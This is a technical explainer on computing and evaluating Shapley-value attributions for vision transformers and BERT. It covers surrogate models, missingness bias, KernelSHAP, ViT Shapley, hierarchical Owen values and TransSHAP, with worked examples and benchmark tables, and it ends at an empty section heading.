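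Covert and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on partial images, once with attention masking and once with zero pixels. The two fine-tuned versions performed about equally well, and better than all the others at every level of removal. The choice between masking and zero pixels therefore matters little once a model has learned to handle missing patches. That ability matters more for Shapley values than for leave-one-out, because Shapley values require coalitions of every size, including ones with only a few visible patches.

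The 25% figure applies to random patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) masked more than half the patches, mostly background, and ViT-B/16 became slightly more accurate. Masking patches in the opposite order reduced accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were masked.

### What the surrogate learns

The fine-tuned copy is known as a surrogate. Call the original model $f$, the surrogate $g$, the full image $x$ and its visible patches $x_S$. Training minimises the average divergence

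$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\Vert\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For each image, Covert and colleagues draw the number of visible patches uniformly, then pick that many patches at random. The surrogate receives only those patches and is trained to match the original model's prediction for the whole image.

Many images can share the same visible patches and differ elsewhere, so the surrogate has to give one answer for all of them. Let $m_c = \mathbb{E}[f_c(x)\mid x_S]$ be the original model's average probability for class $c$ over these images. For fixed visible patches, the expected loss is

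$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_c f_c(x)\log f_c(x)\,\Big|\,x_S\Bigr] - \sum_c m_c\log g_c(x_S).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the surrogate. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c m_c \log m_c$ turns the whole expression into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(m\,\Vert\,g(x_S)\bigr) + \text{constant}.$$

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $g(x_S) = m$. An ideal surrogate therefore predicts the original model's expected output given the visible patches.

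For example, suppose the visible patches show only brown fur. The original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 in half of the images with these patches and 0.3 in the other half. The surrogate's best answer is 0.6. If "not dog" is the only other class, the average divergence between this answer and the full-image predictions is still about 0.2. So even a perfect removal method would not score zero in the experiment above. This unavoidable divergence is the same for every method, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

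*FW-Shapley* (2025), which trains a surrogate with the same loss, notes that the method of sampling coalitions doesn't change this ideal solution. A real network only approximates it, probably best for coalitions like those that were common in training. A classifier trained with random masking from the start needs no surrogate, since it already estimates the probability of each class given the visible patches. Covert and colleagues train a second network on the surrogate's outputs in their method for Shapley values, which the next section covers.

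### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how one removes part of an image, rather than by the loss of its content. They removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S, a small ViT. When half of each image was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Even when only a quarter was blacked out, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

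This bias can make explanations meaningless. LIME, a popular attribution method, hides random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches are visible. It uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the top patches from runs with different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Blacking out the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's prediction about as quickly as blacking out random ones. For ViT-S, they dropped the hidden patches' tokens, so no fill colour was needed, and LIME's ranking was clearly better than random.

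The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It showed considerably less bias than the ResNet, so part of the advantage comes from the ViT itself. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

Jain and colleagues conclude that a ViT needs no retraining if one drops tokens. When they trained a ViT-S with half the patches missing, its predictions changed under removal about as often as the standard model's. Covert and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning helps. One reason for the conflict may be that a model's probabilities can change while its top class stays the same, and those changes affect Shapley values. But Covert and colleagues report similar results for accuracy, so differences between the models and datasets probably matter too. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*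 (2025) repeats the claim that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, which seems too strong when most of an image is missing.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) introduces MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. The paper describes a ViT that detects a brain tumour in a full scan but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions and the tumour is still visible. MCal replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. It learns $W$ and $b$ from pairs of complete and partial inputs so that the corrected output for the partial input matches the class predicted for the complete one. For two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total.

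On medical images and text, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or attention masking did. Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by how far the overall class frequencies shift after removal. A model that guessed at random with the right frequencies would score perfectly, so this measure alone is weak evidence. They also found that accuracy improved at every level of removal, and that LIME's explanations of the brain scans scored better on the sufficiency test. But MCal only adjusts the logits, so it can't recover evidence the network failed to extract from the visible patches. With 1,000 classes, it would also need about a million parameters and could overfit.

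*ShapBPT* (2026) argues that vision transformers are harder to explain by masking because they are so robust to missing patches. If hiding a patch barely changes the output, small errors can dominate the differences in output between coalitions.

### Transformer input sampling

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, build an attribution method directly on dropped tokens. It works in four steps:

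1. Run the full image and collect every entry of the patch vectors in every layer. Each entry gives one number per patch, and so a small map of the image.
2. Group similar maps into 1,024 clusters and take the average map of each.
3. For each average map, keep the 98 patches with the highest values, drop the other 98 and record the probability of the target class.
4. Score each patch by the average of these probabilities over all the runs that included it.

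If a patch appeared in only two runs, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, its score would be 0.8. The method needs no fill colour and no retraining. However, it drops half the patches, whereas Covert and colleagues found little drift in unmodified models with up to 25% dropped. The scores also come from coalitions of one size, so they aren't Shapley values.

Englebert and colleagues tested the method with insertion and deletion on 5,000 ImageNet images. The test itself works on pixels, so it needs something to replace the ones it removes, and the researchers tried four replacements. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for ViT-Base; higher is better.

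| Method | Mean colour | Black | Random | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer input sampling | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| TransMM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Rollout | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Integrated gradients rank first among attribution methods when the test blurs pixels, but far behind when it paints over them. Blurring doesn't remove all the information, because Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the object in completely blurred images. A ranking of attribution methods can therefore depend as much on how the test removes pixels as on the attributions.

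### Removing a word from BERT

Text offers more options, because a word can be deleted without leaving a gap. The table shows what BERT receives when "not" is removed from "the film was not good".

| Removal method | Input |
|---|---|
| Deletion | the film was good |
| [MASK] token | the film was [MASK] good |
| [PAD] token | the film was [PAD] good |
| Attention masking | "the", "film", "was" and "good", with "good" still in fifth place |
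| Sampling | an average over "the film was very good", "the film was really good" and so on |

Deletion produces a fluent sentence here, but it moves "good" from fifth to fourth place, which changes its position embedding. In a long review, deleting an early word shifts every word after it. Attention masking avoids this shift and is equivalent to dropping a token from a ViT.

BERT is pre-trained with [MASK], but fine-tuning for classification usually doesn't include it, so the classifier may not have learned what to predict from it. Replacing a word with [PAD] and letting the other words attend to it gives BERT an unfamiliar token, because attention masking normally hides [PAD]. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) still removes words this way, though for models that combine images and text.

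In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) object that any fixed replacement takes the sentence outside the training data. They instead average the classifier's prediction over possible words for the gap, weighting each word by its probability under a language model. If the language model gave "very" a probability of 0.7 and "not" 0.3, and the classifier's probabilities of "positive" with those words were 0.9 and 0.1, the result would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. This average explicitly estimates the expected output that Covert and colleagues train a surrogate to predict. The method requires many runs of the classifier, and the language model may fill the gap with the removed word.

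### Why unfamiliar inputs matter

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to explaining a model with unfamiliar inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Another common objection is that one can't tell whether the score fell because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. They find this unconvincing because, for a given trained model, replacing the word did change the score.

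They imagine a BERT fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the only word leaves [MASK], which never appeared in fine-tuning. Suppose two copies trained from different random seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives [MASK] 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The attribution of "good" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

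Hase and colleagues compared removal methods on BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, which they fine-tuned on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with ten random seeds each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Attention masking and [MASK] worked best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on the same data. Sampling replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Averaging over plausible words should work well in theory, but the language model may have produced poor replacements when many words were missing. The experiment did not include [PAD].

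Hase and colleagues then added a copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but most tokens removed at random. This improved accuracy on partial inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. As Covert and colleagues found for images, training on partial inputs matters more than the removal method. Such training also gives text tests a firmer basis, as a later section discusses.

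### Is the surrogate still the same model?

Jain and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a retrained model might not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues make the same objection to judging explanations with a separate evaluation model. They propose training the model on text with missing words before anyone uses it, so that the model being explained is the one in use, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

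One defence of the surrogate is that it learns from the original model's predictions, not the true labels, so if the original misclassifies huskies as wolves, the surrogate learns to do so too. Its ideal output is an average of the original's outputs, and the two models should agree exactly when every patch is visible. Researchers can check this agreement directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the surrogate is accurate on images with hidden patches.

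Even an ideal surrogate can credit a patch that the original model ignores. For the ViT that recognises boats by the water around them, the surrogate will still predict "boat" when only the hull is visible, because images with a hull usually contain water. The hull therefore gets credit, although changing it would not affect the original model. *FW-Shapley* defends this choice by arguing that it measures how much the model relies on the information a feature conveys.

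Filling the hidden patches with random ones from other images would give the hull no credit, but the model would have to classify a hull surrounded by pieces of kitchens and lawns. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes a related dispute over whether an explanation should show what changes the model's prediction or what causes the outcome. The surrogate can be misleading about which pixels a trained ViT uses. It is better suited to finding which parts of the image are informative about the ViT's prediction.

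## How are Shapley values computed for ViT?

Once a surrogate can score any coalition of patches, computing the exact Shapley values for an image with 196 patches requires scoring about $10^{59}$ coalitions. Scoring one coalition took about 4 milliseconds on the graphics card that Covert and colleagues used. At that speed, 16 patches (65,536 coalitions) would take about four and a half minutes and 30 patches about 51 days. For 196 patches, one can score a small sample of the coalitions or merge the patches into larger regions. Covert and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the values, a method they call ViT Shapley.

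### Sampling orders and coalitions

Permutation sampling, the most direct estimate, averages the changes in the score over a few random orders of the patches instead of all of them. Each order of 196 patches needs 195 new evaluations, because the empty and full images need scoring only once for all orders.

In the earlier "not good" example, a single order gives "not" a score of either −0.1 or −0.8, although its Shapley value is −0.45. The two words' scores add up to −0.4 in both orders. Efficiency therefore holds however few orders one samples, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a form of relevance propagation, uses 64 orders over image segments as its reference for 50 images.

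KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores $\phi_i$ whose sum over each coalition comes close to the change in output that the coalition produces:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The sum covers every coalition except the empty and the full one, and the weight $w(S)$ is proportional to $(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!$. With these weights, the exact solution gives the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$ and fits the scores to that sample. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws contain a single patch or all but one, and 0.2% contain exactly half.

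For "not good", there are two coalitions to fit, with equal weight. "Not" alone changes the probability by −0.1 and "good" alone by +0.4. Using these changes as the scores would fit both coalitions exactly, but they sum to +0.3 and the constraint requires −0.4. The best fit that meets the constraint lowers each score by 0.35, which gives −0.45 and +0.05, the Shapley values from the first section. This fit misses both coalitions by 0.35 because fixed scores can't represent the interaction between the words.

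Paired sampling improves the estimate with little extra computation by also evaluating the complement of every sampled coalition. It helps because the Shapley value depends only on the differences $v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$. Any component shared by $v(S)$ and $v(N\setminus S)$ cancels when we average over an order and its reverse. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the same property to build a faster regression.

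Even so, KernelSHAP is slow for a full grid of patches. Covert and colleagues ran it with paired sampling until the estimates converged, which took 30 minutes to 2 hours and roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million model evaluations per image.

### Merging patches into regions

With fewer players, Shapley values can be computed exactly. shapiq's *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, an example from a Python library for Shapley values, divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid, which gives nine players and 512 coalitions. The image is random noise, so the example demonstrates the code but provides no evidence about ViT. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* tests its method on a ViT with a 4 × 4 grid, where scoring all 65,536 coalitions gives the true values. *ShapleyOG* (2026), another sampling method, also uses 16 players for its two vision transformers. Such benchmarks measure estimation error exactly, but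 they don't show how accurate the same methods would be with 196 players.

A 4 × 4 grid puts about twelve ViT patches into each region, so a dog's ear and the grass behind it may share one score. A region that contains strong evidence both for and against the class may score close to zero.

Merging patches also changes their combined credit. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if patches A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each patch has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A and B together have 2/3. If we merge A and B into one region, the only players are that region and C. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2. Scores from grids of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even when summed over the same area.

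*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, warns that binning inputs can hide narrow peaks in the attribution. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) argues that the unit of attribution needs rethinking and reports lower running times than KernelSHAP and ShapBPT on a ViT-B/16.

### A network that predicts the scores

KernelSHAP solves a new regression from scratch for every image. ViT Shapley instead trains one network, the explainer $\hat\phi$, to solve the regression for all images. The explainer is itself a ViT-Base that takes the complete image and outputs a score for every patch and every class in a single forward pass.

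Training needs no true Shapley values. Each step draws an image $x$, a class $y$ and a coalition $S$ from KernelSHAP's distribution, has the surrogate score the coalition and computes the squared error

$$\Bigl(v_{xy}(S)-v_{xy}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr)^2.$$

The explainer doesn't receive the sampled coalition as input, so it minimizes the average error only if its scores fit all coalitions as well as possible. For a given image, those scores are the Shapley values. The loss comes from FastSHAP, an earlier method that Covert and Lee helped develop.

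To enforce efficiency, Covert and colleagues correct the explainer's output before computing the loss. They compare the sum of the scores with the required total and spread the difference evenly:

$$\hat\phi_i \leftarrow \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v_{xy}(N)-v_{xy}(\varnothing)-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

If the scores sum to 0.6 and the total should be 0.8, each of the 196 patches gets an extra 0.001. The correction leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged.

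The explainer starts from the surrogate's weights because training from scratch worked less well. Covert and colleagues replaced the classification layer with one more attention layer and three fully connected layers, and used 32 coalitions per image in each training step. Training took about 19 hours on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 60 hours on MURA, a dataset of bone X-rays.

### How the loss limits the error

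Covert and colleagues prove that an explainer with a nearly optimal loss must be close to the Shapley values. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be its average loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the loss that the exact values would have. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\bigr\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}, \qquad H_{n-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}.$$

The proof uses the fact that, for one image, the loss is a quadratic function of the scores with its minimum at the Shapley values. The loss curves upwards in every direction from this minimum, and Covert and colleagues calculate its curvature in the flattest direction. Moving the scores a distance $r$ from the minimum raises the loss by at least $r^2/(2H_{n-1})$, so scores with a loss close to the minimum must be close to the Shapley values.

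In the "Not good" example, the exact values miss both coalitions by 0.35, so $\mathcal{L}^* = 0.1225$. Suppose an explainer outputs −0.35 and −0.05 instead of −0.45 and +0.05. It misses the coalitions by 0.25 and 0.45, so its loss is 0.1325 and the excess loss is 0.01. With two players, $H_1 = 1$, and the bound is $\sqrt{0.02} = 0.14$. This equals the true distance, since both scores are off by 0.1. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so the bound is 3.4 times the square root of the excess loss.

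However, the theorem can't establish how accurate a particular explainer is, because finding $\mathcal{L}^*$ requires computing the exact Shapley values. A loss of 0.1325 could come from a nearly perfect explainer of a model with strong interactions or a poor explainer of a model with none. The theorem also bounds only the average error over images, so errors on a few images could still be large. That error is relative to the surrogate's Shapley values rather than the original model's. Covert and colleagues use the result mainly to justify choosing between explainers by their loss on held-out images.

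### The 2022 results

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with attention, gradient and removal methods on ImageNette, MURA and a set of 37 pet breeds. RISE, one of the removal methods, hides random sets of patches 2,000 times and scores each patch by the average probability of the class when that patch is visible. "LRP" in the table is the method of Chefer and colleagues. The first three columns give the deletion score for the true class, where lower is better. The last two give the insertion score averaged over the other classes, where higher is better.

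| Method | Deletion, ImageNette | Deletion, MURA | Deletion, Pets | Other classes, ImageNette | Other classes, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 | 0.672 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.930 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
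| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.505 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.388 | 0.093 | 0.052 |

ViT Shapley has the best score in every column. Its lead is large for deletion on MURA, where it scored 0.307 and the next best method, the plain gradient (not in the table), scored 0.537. The methods were much closer on insertion for the true class. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley scored 0.985, RISE 0.977 and a random order 0.951, and on Pets RISE matched ViT Shapley. The objects in ImageNette are large, so a few patches from almost anywhere are often enough to recognise them.

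How a baseline is implemented can matter as much as which method is chosen. When Covert and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the patch embeddings, it scored 0.942 for deletion on ImageNette, where lower is better. That is hardly better than a random ordering of the patches. When they applied it to the pixels instead, it scored 0.779, the same as LRP.

The last two columns test whether a method can find the patches that favour a class the image doesn't belong to. LRP does no better than a random order, mostly because its maps for different classes look alike. ViT Shapley scores 0.093, four times RISE's score, although this is still a low probability, as expected for an absent class.

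Covert and colleagues also removed random sets of patches and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of the removed patches' scores. For the true class on ImageNette, the correlation was 0.711 for ViT Shapley, 0.705 for LRP, and 0.704 even for rollout. These correlations probably reflect how many patches were removed more than which ones, since a map with the same positive score everywhere would also predict a larger drop for a larger set. Results for the other classes support this reading. Removing patches tends to raise the probability of those classes, and methods with only positive scores, such as RISE, had correlations near −0.68. ViT Shapley had a correlation of +0.67, so its negative scores are informative.

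To check ViT Shapley's estimates, Covert and colleagues compared them with converged KernelSHAP values for 100 ImageNette images, which they treated as the ground truth. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the true class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations per image to match this accuracy, and KernelSHAP with paired sampling needed about 40,000.

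The converged values also did better in the tests, scoring 0.589 on deletion against ViT Shapley's 0.691, and 0.158 on insertion for other classes against 0.093. The explainer therefore misses a good part of the benefit of Shapley values. The comparison is rough, because the KernelSHAP figures come from only 100 images.

### Does the surrogate favour its own explainer?

These tests particularly suit ViT Shapley because a Shapley value is an average of the same kind of changes that deletion and insertion measure, whereas attention and gradient methods never use partial images. The same surrogate was also used both to train the explainer and to score the explanations. If the surrogate responds oddly to some partial images, the explainer learns those responses and scores well for reproducing them. RISE and leave-one-out were at a further disadvantage because they hid patches by setting pixels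 to zero, while the tests used attention masking.

Covert and colleagues tried to rule out some of this on ImageNette. They removed patches in order from highest score to lowest and measured how accurately four different models classified what was left.

| Model that classifies the partial images | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The surrogate | ViT Shapley reduces accuracy fastest |
| A separate model trained with random patches missing | ViT Shapley reduces accuracy fastest |
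| A model retrained on the images with top-scoring patches removed | Several other methods reduce accuracy faster |
| The same retraining without position embeddings | ViT Shapley is fastest while few patches are missing |

The separate model wasn't used to train the explainer, so ViT Shapley's success with that model is the best evidence that it doesn't merely exploit the surrogate.

Covert and colleagues attribute ViT Shapley's loss in the third row to leaked information. If a method removes exactly the patches that show a parachute, it leaves a parachute-shaped hole, and a model retrained on such images can learn to recognise the hole. A more precise explanation then scores worse. Without position embeddings, the model has no information about where the missing patches were, and ViT Shapley regains its lead at first. This result supports the leakage hypothesis, but the model without position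 embeddings is a different and more limited classifier. When they instead added patches from the highest score down, ViT Shapley came first with all four models.

In another check, Covert and colleagues avoided the surrogate by explaining a classifier they had trained with random masking from the start. ViT Shapley again had the best (lowest) deletion score on ImageNette, at 0.736, compared with 0.793 for RISE and 0.806 for LRP.

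ViT Shapley did not lead in an independent test with an ordinary classifier. Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that ViT Shapley's explainer interprets the surrogate rather than the model in use. They perturbed the most salient pixels of ImageNet images and measured the average drop in a standard ViT-B's confidence, where a larger drop is better. ViT Shapley scored 0.676, behind Chefer and colleagues' method at 0.715 and barely ahead of rollout at 0.671. This test differs from the original ones in several ways, including the number of classes and how content is removed, so it shows that ViT Shapley's 2022 lead depends on the test conditions but doesn't isolate the surrogate as the cause.

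In ImageNette images, ViT Shapley often highlights the background, such as the sky around a parachute or the face of a man holding a fish. Covert and colleagues read this as evidence that the classifier relies on such cues. But a surrogate can assign importance to patches that the original model doesn't use, so confirming this would require changing the background, such as the sky, and rerunning the original classifier.

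### Cheaper explainers

Once trained, ViT Shapley explains an image in about 10 milliseconds. By the timings above, paired KernelSHAP would need roughly four minutes per image for the same accuracy. With its 19 hours of training on ImageNette, ViT Shapley therefore takes less total time only after about 300 images, or more if one counts the surrogate's training. *OperatorSHAP* remarks that few people outside industry need that many explanations before the model changes.

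*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) points out that a surrogate and an explainer at least double the training, memory and inference requirements. Its method, AutoGnothi, freezes the classifier and trains a narrow side network that takes the classifier's internal vectors as input, so training needs no backward pass through the classifier. The side network's vectors can have 96 entries when the classifier's have 768. The method also applies to BERT, whose learned explainers come up in the next section.

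The training labels can also take little compute to produce. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trained an explainer directly on noisy KernelSHAP estimates from only 512 samples. The explainer's predictions were more accurate than its training labels when both were compared with estimates from a million samples. An explainer that has to fit many images can't reproduce the random errors in each label, so those errors largely average out, though systematic errors would not.

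One can even avoid training an explainer for each new task. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) takes the change in weights that let one ViT explain itself and adds it to another ViT, which then outputs patch scores in a single pass. The reference values came from KernelSHAP with 500 perturbations per image. The ViT-B/32 model has only 49 patches at 224 pixels, but 500 is still a small sample compared with the tens of thousands that Covert and colleagues needed for 196 patches.

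Fan and colleagues remove the separate explainer by building the scores into the classifier. Their ViT has no [CLS] token and outputs a score for each patch and class. Each class's logit is the sum of its patch scores, so efficiency holds automatically if an empty image is given a value of zero. They compute the Shapley loss from a second pass through the same network with some patches missing. Their fine-tuned ViT-B reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the standard version, and scored 0.803 in the confidence test described above. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses a similar design with convolutional networks and reports more accurate Shapley values than FastSHAP on small images.

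The 0.803 and ViT Shapley's 0.676 were measured on different networks, so they don't show that one method explains the same model better. The Shapley loss also changes the model. In ViT Shapley, the coalition scores are fixed, and no explainer can remove the error caused by interactions between patches. Training with the Shapley loss lets the network lower that error by making its patches interact less. A classifier trained this way may be easier to explain partly because it has become simpler, and the approach can't explain a deployed classifier without altering it.

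The theorem for ViT Shapley doesn't give guarantees for individual explanations, but other work aims to provide them. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values and certified bounds for neural networks, partly to provide a more reliable reference for testing estimators. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out examples to control how often a method errs.

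Researchers also disagree about whether additive scores suit transformers. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) defends KernelSHAP for ViT against one argument that additive scores are unsuitable. That argument assumes that the input can contain identical tokens, which position embeddings make very unlikely for patches.

### Searching for the best order

The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the patches, so a method can do well on them without first computing Shapley values. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a one-pass explainer directly on differentiable versions of the two tests and produces pixel-level maps. Other methods search for a good order separately for each image.

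Greedy search divides the image into $n$ regions, finds the one that most improves an objective, keeps it, and then tries all the remaining regions again. This takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$ trials, which is 1,275 for 50 regions and 19,306 for 196 patches. In Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, the objective for a set of regions $X$ out of all regions $U$ is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U\setminus X),$$

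where $G$ is the model's output for the visible regions. A set scores well if it supports the class on its own and if the class loses support without it. For "not good" and the target class "negative", "not" scores 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.4 and "good" scores 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.4, so "not" comes first. Apart from the constant $G(U)$, this is the difference between a coalition and its complement that also determines the Shapley value.

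*Less is More* (2025) saves time by searching from both ends, filling the bottom of the ranking with low-gain regions. PhaseWin instead scans all regions only at the start of each phase, discards the unpromising ones for the rest of that phase and compares the others in small groups. Gu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-L/14 and two convolutional encoders. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14 on misclassified images, with the model's wrong prediction as the target class.

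| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.413 | 0.161 | 5,000 |
| Greedy search | 0.684 | 0.065 | 1,756 |
| PhaseWin | 0.642 | 0.071 | 1,027 |

Across all nine combinations of model and target in classification, PhaseWin kept 92.5% of greedy search's insertion score with 1.83 times fewer evaluations. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than the theoretical drop from quadratic to linear complexity that Gu and colleagues derive.

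The large lead over RISE is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that ordered search optimises what the insertion and deletion metrics measure, which gives it an advantage over any method that scores regions for another purpose. The search also produces only a ranking. If two regions contain the same evidence, greedy search puts one near the top and may put the other far down, because the second adds little once the first is visible. The Shapley value gives both regions the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition.

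## How are Shapley values computed for BERT?

A short sentence has few enough tokens to compute Shapley values exactly. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* uses the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". Each of the six words is a player, and [MASK] replaces hidden words, so the model scores only 64 inputs. A 20-word sentence would require about a million, and BERT accepts up to 512 tokens. Longer texts therefore need sampling, grouping or a learned explainer, as images do.

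### Pieces, words and phrases

The players in a text can be BERT's word pieces, whole words or phrases. The text tool in SHAP, a Python library for Shapley values, hides word pieces. If a text contains "flightless", some coalitions therefore include "flight" without "##less", which gives the word a quite different meaning.

Readers usually want one score per word, so we add up the scores of each word's pieces. If "flight" has +0.1 and "##less" has −0.3, "flightless" gets −0.2. Averaging them would give −0.1, and the word scores would no longer add up to the change in the output. As with merged patches, the sum can differ from the score the word would get as a single player.

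SHAP can also replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask token. If both "not" and "good" are hidden, "the film was not good" becomes "the film was [MASK]". BERT then has no information about how many words are missing, and any words after the gap move to earlier positions.

### Grouping neighbouring words in a tree

SHAP's partition method scores phrases and words together. It arranges the tokens in a binary tree where neighbouring words form pairs, pairs form phrases, and so on up to the whole text. It then divides the credit between the two halves of the text, divides each half's share the same way, and continues down to single tokens. SHAP's *Exact explainer* calls the results Owen values, which come from applying the Shapley value repeatedly to nested groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that "Winter value" is the correct name for this hierarchical version.

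Suppose a model outputs 1 if "waste", "of" and "time" are all visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each word 1/3. If "of" and "time" form one group, the method hides or shows them together when it scores "waste". Adding "waste" changes the output by 0 when the group is hidden and by 1 when it is visible, so "waste" gets 1/2. "Of" and "time" split the other 1/2 equally and get 1/4 each. If the tree groups "waste" with "of" instead, "time" gets 1/2. The scores therefore depend on the tree as well as on the model.

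In return, the method needs far fewer evaluations. In a balanced tree of eight words, a word has three groups beside its path to the top: its neighbour, the next pair and the other half of the text. Each group is either visible or hidden, which gives 8 contexts for the word, compared with 128 for the ordinary Shapley value. With $n$ words there are $n$ contexts per word, so the total number of evaluations grows with $n^2$ instead of $2^n$.

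Even $n^2$ evaluations would be about 262,000 for 512 tokens, so users normally set a limit. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notes that the method then often assigns credit to a group of tokens without dividing it among them. This can suit text, where a phrase may be the natural unit. But a reader who sees the same colour on every word of a phrase can't tell whether the words contribute equally or the method stopped early.

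### TransSHAP

Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, use whole words as players. Their method, TransSHAP, adapts KernelSHAP to BERT in four steps:

1. Split the text into words, selected punctuation marks and emojis, and give each distinct item a number.
2. Let KernelSHAP change some of these items to create altered texts.
3. Run BERT's tokenizer on each altered text and compute the class probabilities.
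4. Return the probabilities to KernelSHAP, which fits one score per item.

Because the tokenizer runs after the words have changed, no coalition contains half a word.

Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated TransSHAP on a multilingual BERT they had fine-tuned on 87,428 English tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. In one tweet that the model classified as negative, "hate" contributed strongly to the prediction and "lol" slightly opposed it. The model's accuracy was only 66.6%, so the predictions being explained will often be wrong.

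The evaluation was a survey in which 38 people compared three ways of displaying an explanation. TransSHAP shows a bar for each word, in sentence order. LIME's display received 54.3% of the votes for best overall, TransSHAP's 40.0% and SHAP's standard display 5.7%. The survey measured how much people liked the displays and didn't test whether the scores were faithful.

TransSHAP replaces hidden words with random ones, which often produces nonsense. Kokalj and colleagues suggest using a language model to choose more natural replacements, similar to the averaging method of Kim and colleagues.

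### Scores that change with the random seed

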